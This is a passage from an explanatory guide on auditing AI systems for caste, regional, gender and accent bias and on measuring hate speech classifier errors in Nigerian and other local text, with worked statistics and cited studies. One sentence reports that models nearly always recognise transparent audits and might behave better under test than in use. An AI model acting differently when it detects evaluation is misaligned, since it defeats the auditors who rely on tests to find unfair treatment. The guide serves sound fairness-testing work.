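Changing only the name in a sentence can make it ungrammatical. In Hindi, "Ramesh came late" is *Ramesh der se aaya*, but for Priya the verb becomes *aayi*. If a program swaps the name without changing the verb, the system may give the new sentence a lower score because of the grammatical mistake. Caste and region are easier to test than gender in Hindi, because the engineer can use two men's names and keep the verb the same. For the Konkani version of AmchiBias, a native speaker corrected the gender and case endings in machine translations.

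Swapping the group can also make a sentence implausible. Toddy tappers collect sap from palm trees, so if a model assigns a higher probability to "the toddy tappers climbed the palms" than to the same sentence about landlords, the difference may reflect the job rather than prejudice. The Goan researchers replaced these details with neutral ones, such as "working long hours" for "tapping toddy", and deleted the sentence if no neutral version was possible. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the setting in which people are most likely to express prejudice against toddy tappers.

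The names in a pair should match in gender and, as far as possible, in length, age and how common they are. It is convenient to keep the first name and change only the surname. Each group needs many names, because with only one or two, an unusual result for a single surname looks like bias against the whole group.

Testing a version with no name shows which of the two named versions the system treats differently. When Abdullah X added this condition to the study of Chilean surnames, Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with elite names 2.7 points lower than the same profiles without a name. Profiles with common names scored 3.3 points lower, and those with rare names 5.8 points lower. Comparing only elite with common names would have shown a gap of about 0.6 points and missed the larger effect of including a name.

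The result for rare names also shows why a test needs rare names from outside the minority. If a tribal surname is rare and the majority surname is common, a system that marks down any unfamiliar name will seem prejudiced against the tribe. Adding equally rare majority surnames separates the two explanations. (The rare Chilean names appeared on a smaller set of profiles, so their larger loss is only a rough figure.)

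Engineers should also check that the test can detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this by planting disparities of known size and confirming that their measurements rose and fell with the size of the disparity. Similarly, a team can subtract 0.2 points from every score for one group and check that its analysis detects the 0.2-point drop. It can also swap an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, to see how much the scores change when the person's group stays the same.

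### What a name tells the system

Names usually signal several things at once. Abdullahi suggests a Muslim man from northern Nigeria, while Chukwuemeka suggests a Christian Igbo from the south-east. If a hiring screen scores them differently, the cause could be religion, ethnicity or region. The Yoruba include many Muslims and many Christians, so comparing Muslim and Christian names within that group would help isolate the effect of religion.

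Indian surnames have the same problem. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compares surnames associated with the constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames. One example pairs Damor, a tribal surname from western India, with Tiwari, a Brahmin surname from the north, so region changes as well as status. Another uses Nadar as a protected surname, although Tamil Nadu classes the Nadars as a "backward class", a separate category from the Scheduled Castes. An average over many surnames is less affected by such errors than a single pair is.

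The system may also infer less from a name than a local recruiter would. If a model doesn't associate a surname with any caste, a swap test using that surname can't show how the model treats caste. The team can check for this by asking the model, separately from the test, what it infers from each name.

Stating the group outright, as *FairI Tales* does, removes this doubt but makes the purpose of the test obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognise transparent audits, so a model might behave better in the test than in use. A CV can signal caste less obviously, for example through a scholarship for Scheduled Caste students or membership of a Dalit students' association. These cues convey more than caste (a scholarship is also an achievement), so the other version of the CV needs an equivalent one.

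### When the answer should depend on the group

A swap test usually assumes that the two outputs should be the same, which isn't true of every task. India reserves some public jobs and university places for Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Software that checks eligibility for them has to take caste into account, though it should rely on the applicant's certificate and not guess from a surname.

Advice can be wrong because it ignores the person's group. Nawale and colleagues count it as a form of bias when a model suggests a meat dish to a community widely known to be vegetarian. A recipe service that gave every community the same menu would pass a swap test but still suggest unsuitable dishes to some users.

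Content moderation is harder to test this way because changing the group named can change whether a sentence is abusive. "Chamar" is both a caste name and a common insult, so "You are a Chamar" is more likely to be abuse than "You are a Brahmin". A filter that gives both sentences the same score is probably missing abuse. But "My neighbour is a Chamar" should be as acceptable as "My neighbour is a Brahmin". Before running the test, the team therefore has to decide what result it expects from each pair, preferably with help from people in the group.

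### Scores, yes-or-no answers and rankings

A test can miss bias if it asks the model only for yes-or-no answers. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5. When they asked for a yes or no instead, it shortlisted both versions every time. A penalty for a surname could go undetected in the same way. A team should therefore record scores wherever it can and include candidates close to the pass mark, because a small penalty could change their outcome.

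Asking a model to rank candidates side by side creates other problems. In Roy and colleagues' tests, all four models picked the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second, and two of them usually picked even the weaker CV when it came second. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite preference, for whoever came first, and it was as large as any demographic effect they measured. When two applications differed only in race or only in a hobby, their models always declared a tie. These ties are poor evidence of fairness, because the model can detect that the applications otherwise match. Scoring each application in a separate request avoids both problems, and a system that will rank people needs testing in both orders.

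### How large a gap the data rule out

Suppose a team runs 400 pairs through a system that rates applicants from 1 to 5. The average rating is 0.12 points lower with the minority name (the mean score gap from the transfer experiments), and the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.9. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.12 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.12 \pm 0.088,$$

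or from 0.03 to 0.21. Zero lies outside it, so the gap is statistically significant.

Before the test, the team should decide how large a gap it would tolerate, based on how the gap would affect applicants. If 6% of applicants score less than 0.09 points above the pass mark, taking 0.09 points off everyone's score would reject that 6%. Suppose the team accepts a gap of up to 0.09 points in either direction.

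An equivalence test then assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin and requires evidence that it is smaller, whereas an ordinary test assumes that there is no gap and looks for evidence of one. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gap of 0.09 or more and one against a gap of −0.09 or less, and the system passes only if the data reject both. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely between −0.09 and 0.09. Here the estimate of 0.12 is itself outside the margin and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.19, so the system fails.

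The table adds three invented results with the same standard deviation.

| Pairs | Mean gap | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero | Shown to be within ±0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | yes | no |
| 100 | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.30 | no | no |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | yes | yes |

With 100 pairs, the same gap of 0.12 is no longer statistically significant. A careless team would report no bias, although the data are compatible with a gap of 0.30. A team could even make its system look fair by running a smaller test. With 10,000 pairs, the test can detect a real gap that is smaller than the team's limit.

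Showing that a gap is small takes a lot of data. Even if the true gap were zero, the team would need about 860 independent pairs for an 80% chance of passing.

Pairs are often not independent. An engineer might get 400 pairs by putting 20 pairs of names into each of 20 applications. If one application mentions a village school and the system reacts to that detail together with a minority name, all 20 of its pairs will show a similar gap. With $m$ pairs per application and a correlation of $\rho$ between their gaps, $n$ pairs are worth only about

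$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For $\rho = 0.3$, the 400 pairs are worth $400/6.7 \approx 60$. The interval widens to between −0.11 and 0.35, and the significant result disappears.

The simplest remedy is to average the gaps within each application and analyse the 20 averages. A better one is to write more applications, since adding an application provides much more information than adding a name pair. The test also needs a range of surnames, because using the same two in all 20 applications shows how the system treats those surnames but little about how it treats the castes they stand for.

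### Tests of hiring systems with Indian names

The hiring experiment with British and Indian interviews included a swap test of this kind. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (*Invisible Filters*, 2025) took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, with a different name in each version. The names covered every combination of male or female, northern or southern, and upper or lower caste. GPT-4o rated all 400 versions on four qualities, including how employable the person seemed. The analysis treated the eight versions of each transcript as related rather than as separate interviews.

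Neither caste nor region had a significant effect on any rating. Gender had a small effect on two ratings, but it disappeared in a follow-up comparison. The researchers had replaced universities, cities and organisations with placeholders to protect the speakers' privacy, so the name was almost the only clue to caste. They did not run an equivalence test, so the results don't show that the effect of caste is negligible.

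Roy and colleagues ran a larger test on CVs for 14 kinds of job in India, from software to surgery. They used 15 versions of a CV for each job, each with different qualifications, and had four open models score every version under 80 different names. Surnames from protected castes and tribes made no significant difference to the scores or to shortlisting.

Some individual scores still differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave 85 points to both an IT worker called Pooja Nadar and one called Pooja Duraisamy for the full CV. After the researchers removed two qualifications, Nadar dropped to 55 and Duraisamy to 78. DeepSeek gave a surgeon called Rahul Damor 30 points and one called Rahul Tiwari 70. Other gaps went the opposite way. Nemotron gave a lawyer called Sneha Yadav 78 points and one called Sneha Jha only 55. The researchers associate the surname Yadav with groups eligible for reserved places.

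These cases are weak evidence of caste bias. The researchers looked for them after seeing the results, and testing 80 names on 210 CVs with four models produces about 67,000 scores, so a few large gaps are likely by chance. But gaps of that size would be a fault even if they arose by chance. An applicant who loses 40 points because of a surname is no better off because someone of another caste lost 23. A team that finds such a pair should run it many times, with other first names, to see whether the gap persists. It should also report how many swaps change the decision, not only the average gap.

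Vohra and Ravikiran's results are similar to those of the two Indian studies. They sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Most of the models in the Chilean study also passed an equivalence test.

Results differ between studies. Roy and colleagues cite Zaveri and Shah (2025), who found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. In an earlier test, the University of Washington (2024) reported that seven of eight models produced significant amounts of biased text in conversations about race and caste, particularly caste.

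These findings also seem to conflict with *FairI Tales*, in which models readily picked Dalits as criminals. Differences between the tasks could explain this. *FairI Tales* names the caste, gives no evidence about the person and asks the model to choose between two groups, while a CV lists qualifications and hints at caste only through a surname. A surname on a detailed CV probably has little effect on average, but these findings don't show what happens when an application is short or states the person's caste.

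### Accents and ways of speaking

Swapping names can't reveal a penalty for how people speak, which could be the larger problem in Rao and colleagues' interviews. With names removed, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both rated Indian speakers lower than British speakers on employability, positive impression and storytelling. Median ratings on these qualities were 2 to 2.75 out of 5 for the Indian transcripts and 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. On the fourth quality, self-promotion, only GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly between the two groups. After the researchers adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and confident or hesitant wording, the British speakers still scored 0.44 points higher on employability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling.

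The two groups of speakers weren't well matched, though. The Indians were all students aged 18 to 23, while half the British group was 30 or older and probably had more work experience to describe. The British speakers also had English as their first language, and the transcription software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Some of the gap could therefore come from better interviews by the British speakers or more accurate transcripts of them. Having Indian and British recruiters rate the same transcripts would show whether people see the difference too.

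An engineer can get closer to the cause by changing the wording while keeping the content the same. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, did this with 100 interview questions and answers. Models rated answers with hedges such as "I think" lower than equivalent answers without them. Hedging had no significant association with the ratings in Rao and colleagues' interviews, but those speakers differed in many other ways, which could have hidden an effect.

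Companies that interview people by voice also need to test the effect of accent. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much speech models' answers changed with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 speakers, the average difference was 1.97 when the models reviewed a job candidate and 8.25 when they gave advice. The models ranked similarly on a separate set of recordings (rank correlation 0.76). A model that shows little difference when reviewing candidates may still give different career advice to people with different accents. Real recordings also differ in pitch, speed and sound quality, so an accent test is less controlled than one that changes only a name.

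A system can be equally polite to everyone and still help some people less. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), 88% of comparisons between accents were ties on respectfulness, but one model, LFM2-Audio, scored 0.59 points lower on helpfulness when answering an Eastern European accent than a southern British one. The overall effect was probably small, because when an AI judge chose the best and worst answers in each group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

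The same method can test a complaints system. An engineer could pair "NEPA has taken light" with "The power has gone out" and check that both messages reach the electricity office. Someone has to know the Nigerian expression and suspect that the system will misclassify it to write this pair. To find expressions that nobody on the team thinks of, the engineer needs real messages from Lagos.

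## Measuring error rates on representative local text

A random sample of the text a system will process after deployment contains local expressions in their natural proportions. People who know the local languages label each message in the sample, and the team counts how often the system disagrees with them to estimate its error rate in use. Labelling takes a lot of work, especially when the cases the team cares about are rare.

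### Hate speech in random Nigerian tweets

In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) tested hate speech classifiers on ordinary Nigerian text. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, and 1% each in Hausa and Yoruba. They drew 30,000 of these tweets at random. Each tweet was labelled by three of four annotators, who came from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups. A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender, and as offensive if it was merely insulting. Only 49 tweets (0.16%) were hateful, and 1.6% were offensive.

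Hate speech is rare, so most researchers find examples by searching for particular words. NaijaHate did this for part of its training data, using insults and the names of groups that Nigerians often target, and a third of the resulting tweets were hateful. Nearly all of those hateful tweets contained a search word, but 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none. A classifier that had only learned to spot the search words could therefore do well on the tweets found by searching and miss almost all the hateful tweets in the random sample.

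### Average precision

The researchers measured performance with average precision. A classifier gives every post a score, and the researcher sorts the posts from most to least suspicious. Precision at any position is the share of posts up to that point that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of this share over the positions of the hateful posts. If the $H$ hateful posts are at positions $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_H$, it equals

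$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\frac{k}{r_k}.$$

Suppose four posts, in order of score, are harmless, hateful, harmless and hateful. The hateful ones are at positions 2 and 4, so average precision is $(1/2 + 2/4)/2$, or 50%. Now suppose harmless posts are 100 times as common and the classifier is just as good, so 100 harmless posts come before the first hateful one and another 100 come between the first and the second. The hateful posts move to positions 101 and 202, and average precision drops to 1%.

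As a baseline, the table includes the average precision from sorting the posts at random, which roughly equals the share of hateful posts. XLM-T is XLM-R with further pretraining on tweets in many languages, and Perspective is a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that uses a BERT-type model.

| Classifier | Its own test set | Suspicious tweets, half of them hateful | Random Nigerian tweets |
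|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | | 50 | 0.16 |
| XLM-T, US labels | 84.2 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T, labels for hate against Fulani herdsmen | 62.0 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| XLM-T, labels from Nigerian protest and election tweets | 70.5 | 63.7 | 1.9 |
| XLM-T, NaijaHate labels | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| Perspective | | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | | 60.3 | 3.1 |

### How much of the fall is due to rarity

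When trained on US labels, XLM-T scored 84.2 on American posts but only 0.6 on random Nigerian tweets. Most of that drop would probably have happened without any change of country. When trained on NaijaHate labels, the same base model fell from 79.0 to 22.5 between two Nigerian test sets, because hateful tweets were rarer in the second set and mostly didn't contain the search words. That drop of about 57 points is roughly two-thirds of the 84 points that the US-labelled classifier lost.

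Differences in points understate how much the choice of labels matters, because average precision can't fall below zero. The set of suspicious tweets gives a better comparison, since half of them are hateful and the rarity of hate doesn't affect the scores. On that set, the US-labelled classifier scored 33 points lower than the one with NaijaHate labels and barely beat a random order. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the US-labelled classifier, because the tweets were selected using ten models with NaijaHate labels, which excludes any hate that all ten missed, and the same annotators labelled the NaijaHate training data and the test data.

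Some of the US-labelled classifier's errors were simple misreadings. For example, it gave very high hate scores to tweets containing the Hausa for "How are you?", which includes a word spelled like an American antisemitic slur.

Labels from the right country aren't enough either. Two of the other classifiers were also trained on Nigerian tweets, but scored only 3.3 and 1.9 on the random sample. Training on hate against Fulani herdsmen, for example, does little to help a classifier recognise hatred of women.

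### Local pretraining and the work left for people

Pretraining on Nigerian tweets also helped. XLM-T is XLM-R further pretrained on 198 million tweets in many languages. When the NaijaHate team used the same number of Nigerian tweets instead, average precision on the random sample rose from 22.5 to 33.1. Using all 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets raised it only to 33.7. BERTweet, which was trained from scratch on English tweets, scored 34.0 without further pretraining on Nigerian tweets, presumably because most Nigerian tweets are in English. Further pretraining on news in Nigerian Pidgin didn't help. A team should therefore look for a base model pretrained on the same kind of writing, not just on text from the same country.

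Even the best of these classifiers isn't accurate enough to moderate without human review. The Nigerian model had no threshold at which it caught more than half of the hateful tweets and more than half of its flags were correct. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of having people review the tweets with the highest scores. Reviewing the top 1% would catch about 60% of the hateful tweets. The top 1% was about 9,200 tweets a day in 2023, which twelve people could review at 100 tweets an hour each. About 1,500 of the roughly 920,000 daily tweets (0.16%) are hateful, so roughly one in ten of the reviewed tweets would be hateful. Catching 76% of the hateful tweets would require reviewing ten times as many tweets.

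### How large the sample has to be

These recall figures are less certain than they look. Recall is the share of truly hateful posts that the system catches, so its precision as an estimate depends on the number of hateful posts in the sample and not on the 30,000 tweets in total. With $H$ hateful posts and a measured recall of $r$, the 95% interval is about

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{H}}.$$

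When 0.16% of tweets are hateful, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 48 hateful tweets. For a measured recall of 60%, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.24/48}$, or 14 points, so the true recall could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If a quarter of the hateful tweets target women, recall for that group is measured on only 12 tweets, and the margin grows to 28 points. Narrowing the overall margin to five points would take about 370 hateful tweets, which would require labelling some 230,000 tweets chosen at random.

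A team can reduce labeling by sampling high-scoring posts at a higher rate and weighting the results. Suppose a system scores 100,000 posts for hate speech. The team labels the 1,000 with the highest scores and a random 2,000 of the other 99,000, and finds 60 hateful posts in the first group and two in the second. Each of those two represents 49.5 posts, so the system's top 1,000 contains about $60/(60 + 99)$, or 38%, of the hateful posts. Without the weights, the estimate would be $60/62$, or 97%.

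Weighting doesn't remove the uncertainty about how much hate the system misses. A random sample of 2,000 posts with two hateful ones could, by chance, come from a group with a much higher or lower share of hateful posts, so the true recall in this example could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 83%. The method works best for estimating how many of the flagged posts are harmless.

Weighting also fails if some posts have no chance of selection. A team might favour posts with many likes because more people see them. But *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that two-thirds of the hateful tweets it examined had received no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes. Sampling in proportion to those reactions would never select these tweets, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

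### Comparing groups

An overall error rate can hide large differences, so a team should calculate the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts flagged) and the false negative rate (the share of hateful posts missed) separately for each language, dialect and group. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ based on $n_1$ and $n_2$ posts, the 95% interval for the difference is about

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

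The numbers in this example are invented.

| | English | Pidgin | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 10,000 | 800 | |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 (2%) | 48 (6%) | 4 points (2.3 to 5.7) |
| Hateful posts | 40 | 5 | |
| Missed | 16 (40%) | 3 (60%) | 20 points (−26 to 66) |

The overall false positive rate is 2.3%, which looks fine, yet harmless posts in Pidgin are three times as likely to get flagged as harmless posts in English. The data show this clearly because harmless posts are plentiful. They can't show whether the system misses more hate in Pidgin. (With only five hateful posts, even the interval is rough.)

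The team can draw extra posts in Pidgin, or extra posts that mention the Fulani, as long as it chooses at random within each group and weights the groups correctly in any overall figure. Searching for insults would bring back the problem with keyword samples. The team also needs to compare error rates separately by the language of a post and by the group it mentions, because a system might handle posts in Hausa well and still flag any post that mentions Muslims.

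Precision is a poor measure for comparing groups because it depends on how common hate is. If a system catches a share $T$ of hateful posts and wrongly flags a share $F$ of harmless ones, and a share $\pi$ of all posts is hateful, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

A system that flags 60% of hateful posts ($T$) and 1% of other posts ($F$) everywhere has a precision of 51% where 1.7% of posts are hateful, but only 11% where 0.2% are. A larger Twitter study found those shares of hateful posts in its samples from India and Kenya, respectively, and the best average precision was 42.9% for India and 9.1% for Kenya. The difference in prevalence could produce such a gap, so these scores don't show that classifiers are better at recognizing hate speech in Indian tweets.

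### Eight languages and four countries

That study, *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used tweets from a single day in September 2022. It drew 20,000 at random in each of eight languages, plus 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three people labelled each tweet. The 2026 study extended the samples to 30,000 and relabelled them according to Twitter's own hate speech policy, which doesn't protect political groups. The table gives the highest average precision that any classifier achieved in ranking the tweets.

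| Sample | Best score, HateDay labels | Best score, Twitter's policy | Share hateful under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | 31% | 0.60% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 28% | 0.32% |
| German | 19.3% | 12% | 0.25% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 21% | 0.11% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 8% | 0.12% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 8% | 0.25% |
| English | 10.1% | 11% | 0.19% |
| Turkish | 6.5% | 2% | 0.50% |
| India | 42.9% | 28% | 0.56% |
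| Nigeria | 30.9% | 5% | 0.17% |
| United States | 12.3% | 7% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 9.1% | 10% | 0.20% |

With the HateDay labels, scores averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for the other three. But English, which has the most labelled data, did no better than Arabic. Across the twelve samples, scores were higher when the targets in existing research data more closely matched those of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), but did not rise with the amount of data. For example, much of the hate in English and American tweets was political, which few English datasets cover. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning examples matter as much as the base model.

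The Nigerian result changed the most. Under the HateDay labels, the classifier trained on NaijaHate scored 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. Under Twitter's policy, Perspective came first with only 5%, so the local classifier can't have scored higher than that. Tonneau and colleagues had already warned that the HateDay guidelines gave the Nigerian classifier an advantage because they borrowed from the guidelines behind it. One possible reason for the reversal is that NaijaHate counts attacks on northerners or southerners, while Twitter's policy doesn't include region in its list of characteristics. Chance may also have contributed, since the sample had only about 50 hateful tweets. A local classifier needs testing against the rules it will enforce.

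In the 2026 study, GPT-5.1 also labeled the tweets. It caught much of the hate but wrongly flagged a great many harmless tweets. Its instructions may have contributed, since they listed caste, age and disability, which the annotators' definition left out. Newer chat models might do better, but testing them still requires a random sample of text in the language of use.

### Targeted test suites

A sample with 50 hateful posts is too small to show which kinds of sentence cause the errors. Researchers therefore also write test suites, in which each group of sentences tests one ability. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) contains 36,582 short cases in ten languages, written by native speakers. The cases include many forms of hate, and also harmless sentences that use similar words, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

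The researchers tried the suite on XLM-T after fine-tuning it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its macro F1 scores were between 73% and 85% on ordinary test data in those languages. The table gives its accuracy on four kinds of sentence.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Arabic | Hindi | Mandarin | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanises a group | hateful | 93% | 83% | 98% | 95% |
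| Says something positive about a group | harmless | 48% | 40% | 76% | 81% |
| Negates a hateful statement | harmless | 18% | 10% | 44% | 34% |
| Quotes hate to condemn it | harmless | 10% | 17% | 44% | 38% |

In Hindi, the classifier flagged 60% of the positive statements, so it seems to have treated the name of a group as a sign of hate. In Arabic, it flagged nine in ten replies that quoted hate to condemn it. A platform using this classifier would silence many people who object to abuse. The classifier had no labelled examples in Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin, yet it did much better in Mandarin, perhaps because XLM-R's pretraining text contains more Mandarin.

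Many of the cases are templates in which only the group changes, so they also work as swap tests. In French, the macro F1 score was 71% for sentences about women and 56% for the same sentences about gay people. Teams can add their own groups to these templates.

A test suite can't replace a random sample. The 60% error rate on positive statements in Hindi isn't the false positive rate users would face, because most posts aren't statements of that kind. The mix of cases in a suite also raises classifiers' scores. In HateDay, the average precision over all models was 87.2% on these suites and 9.4% on random tweets, but about 70% of the suites' cases are hateful, so even ranking them at random would score about 70%.

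The choice of abilities has a Western slant because it draws on interviews with campaigners in Britain, the United States and Germany. Other suites reflect local usage more closely. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a suite for Hindi, adds six kinds of multilingual test to 28 existing ones, and every model tested did very badly on the multilingual cases. Ng and colleagues have a similar suite for Southeast Asian languages.

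### Whose judgement the labels carry

An error rate measures disagreement with the annotators, so it is only as reliable as their labels. Labels from one country can mislead in another, even when the language is the same. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judge the same 1,580 English posts, and used the majority judgment in each country as its label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

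Nationality explains less of this than the first figure suggests. Pairs of five-person groups drawn at random from all the annotators agreed 81% of the time, while pairs of countries agreed 78.8% of the time on average. The effect of nationality was therefore modest for most pairs of countries, although it was seven percentage points for Singapore and South Africa. The researchers recruited Singaporeans and Americans through different websites from the others, which could account for some of the difference. They also chose posts likely to be hateful, so people would probably agree more often about ordinary posts.

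GPT-4 matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. The gap remained for posts on which all five annotators from a country agreed, so greater disagreement among Singaporeans doesn't fully explain it. Asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" didn't help. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the result is a reason not to assume that naming a country in a prompt will adapt a system to local norms.

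A national majority can also overrule the people a post attacks. One post in the dataset complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Australian and British annotators called it hateful, but the Singaporeans did not. Malays, a minority in Singapore, may have seen it differently. NaijaHate reduces this problem by using annotators from four ethnic groups, but a majority of three can still outvote the only Fulani annotator on a post about the Fulani. A team should keep each annotator's label so it can check for such splits.

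Annotators also have different tasks in the two kinds of study. Lee and colleagues wanted to know how people in each country judge a post. In the Twitter studies, researchers trained annotators to apply written rules regardless of their own opinions, which suits a platform that has to enforce a policy. The people who wrote those rules decide what counts as hate, and local annotators contribute their knowledge of the language.

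Annotators can disagree even when they follow written rules. In the HateDay samples, all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets, but mostly because so many tweets were obviously harmless. When the team applied Twitter's policy, agreement corrected for chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50). Small error rates also matter more when hate is rare. If one harmless tweet in a thousand were wrongly labelled hateful, a sample of 30,000 would gain 30 false cases alongside some 48 real ones. Evaluators should therefore check every post labelled hateful a second time, as the 2026 study did.

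Teams that reuse public data should find out where the people who wrote it live. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) examines Twitter hate speech datasets in English, Spanish and Arabic, and compares the countries of the tweets' authors with those of all Twitter users, Facebook and Instagram users, and speakers of each language. English hate speech data comes mostly from the United States, so an English test set may contain little text from Lagos or Mumbai.

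### What platforms removed

Platforms rarely publish error rates for the classifiers they use internally, but researchers can sometimes measure the outcome by checking whether posts are still online. In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, Tonneau and colleagues looked up every tweet in their samples. Across the eight languages, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Even this figure overstates enforcement, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets, and violent ones no more often than the rest.

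The study found no clear difference between countries in the share of hateful tweets that were no longer online. In Nigeria, four of the 51 hateful tweets were gone (7.8%), compared with 15.4% in the United States. With so few tweets, the true Nigerian rate could be anywhere from 3% to 19%, so the gap is not clear evidence that Nigeria is neglected.

The evidence on staffing is stronger. The researchers simulated a classifier flagging suspicious tweets for moderators to review, using the moderator numbers the company reported in 2023. English, French and German moderators could have prevented a meaningful share of people's exposure to hate, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets were in effect unmoderated. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because there are more Arabic tweets and partly because the classifier ranks them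 less well.

The study attributes the problem to the company's use of resources rather than the limits of the technology. This is convincing for English and German, because the estimated cost of preventing 80% of contact with hate was far below the largest fines for failing to act. It is less convincing for Arabic, where a better classifier would reduce the number of people needed.

These figures describe Twitter around the time it changed owners in late 2022. The company, now called X, has since cut its moderation staff. Repeating the audit would be difficult because researchers have lost much of their access to platform data. Facebook had similar problems. Leaked documents indicated that it removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

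Perspective, which ranked hate best in eleven of the twelve samples under Twitter's policy, will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped considering new requests to use it in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Organisations that still rely on Perspective will have to choose a replacement and measure its error rates, preferably on the same labelled sample, so that they can see which languages and groups it handles worse than Perspective did.

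## Testing chat models with value surveys and cultural knowledge questions

A chat model can fill in a questionnaire in minutes, whereas labelling thousands of local messages takes weeks. In a value survey, testers ask the model for its opinions, for example on abortion or respect for authority, and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. In a knowledge test, they ask it about everyday facts, such as what young children in northern Nigeria eat as a snack. Neither test includes the task the finished system will perform.

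### From ten answers to a point on a map

Many value tests take their questions from the World Values Survey, which has covered about 120 countries and territories since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place countries on a map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

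The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's priorities, and the qualities children should learn. For each question $q$, the researcher subtracts the human average from the answer and divides by the standard deviation, which gives $z_q$. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds two sets of weights, $a_q$ and $b_q$, that capture as much of the variation in people's answers as two numbers can. The position is

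$$x = 1.81\sum_q a_q z_q + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\sum_q b_q z_q - 0.01.$$

Suppose people rate the importance of God at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 1 has $z = -2$, which moves it towards the secular end of the map.

The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models can have the same position on both axes and still answer several questions differently.

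### Survey questions for BERT-type models

BERT-type models can predict a missing word but can't answer a questionnaire. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) therefore turned survey questions into sentences with a blank, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". They scored each sentence by subtracting the log probability of "unimportant" from that of "important". They tested mBERT, XLM-R and its predecessor, XLM, in 13 languages, including Indonesian, Bengali, Urdu and Tagalog, and matched each language with one country.

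The scores varied between languages, but none of their correlations with the World Values Survey or with a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede was statistically significant. With 13 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. But the scores were also inconsistent between models. On religious values, the correlation between XLM and XLM-R was −0.31, which is hard to explain if both had learned each country's values from its language.

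Arora and colleagues did not correct for how common each answer word is in each language, which the stereotype probes do, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with values. They left the cultural map for later work.

### GPT models on the map

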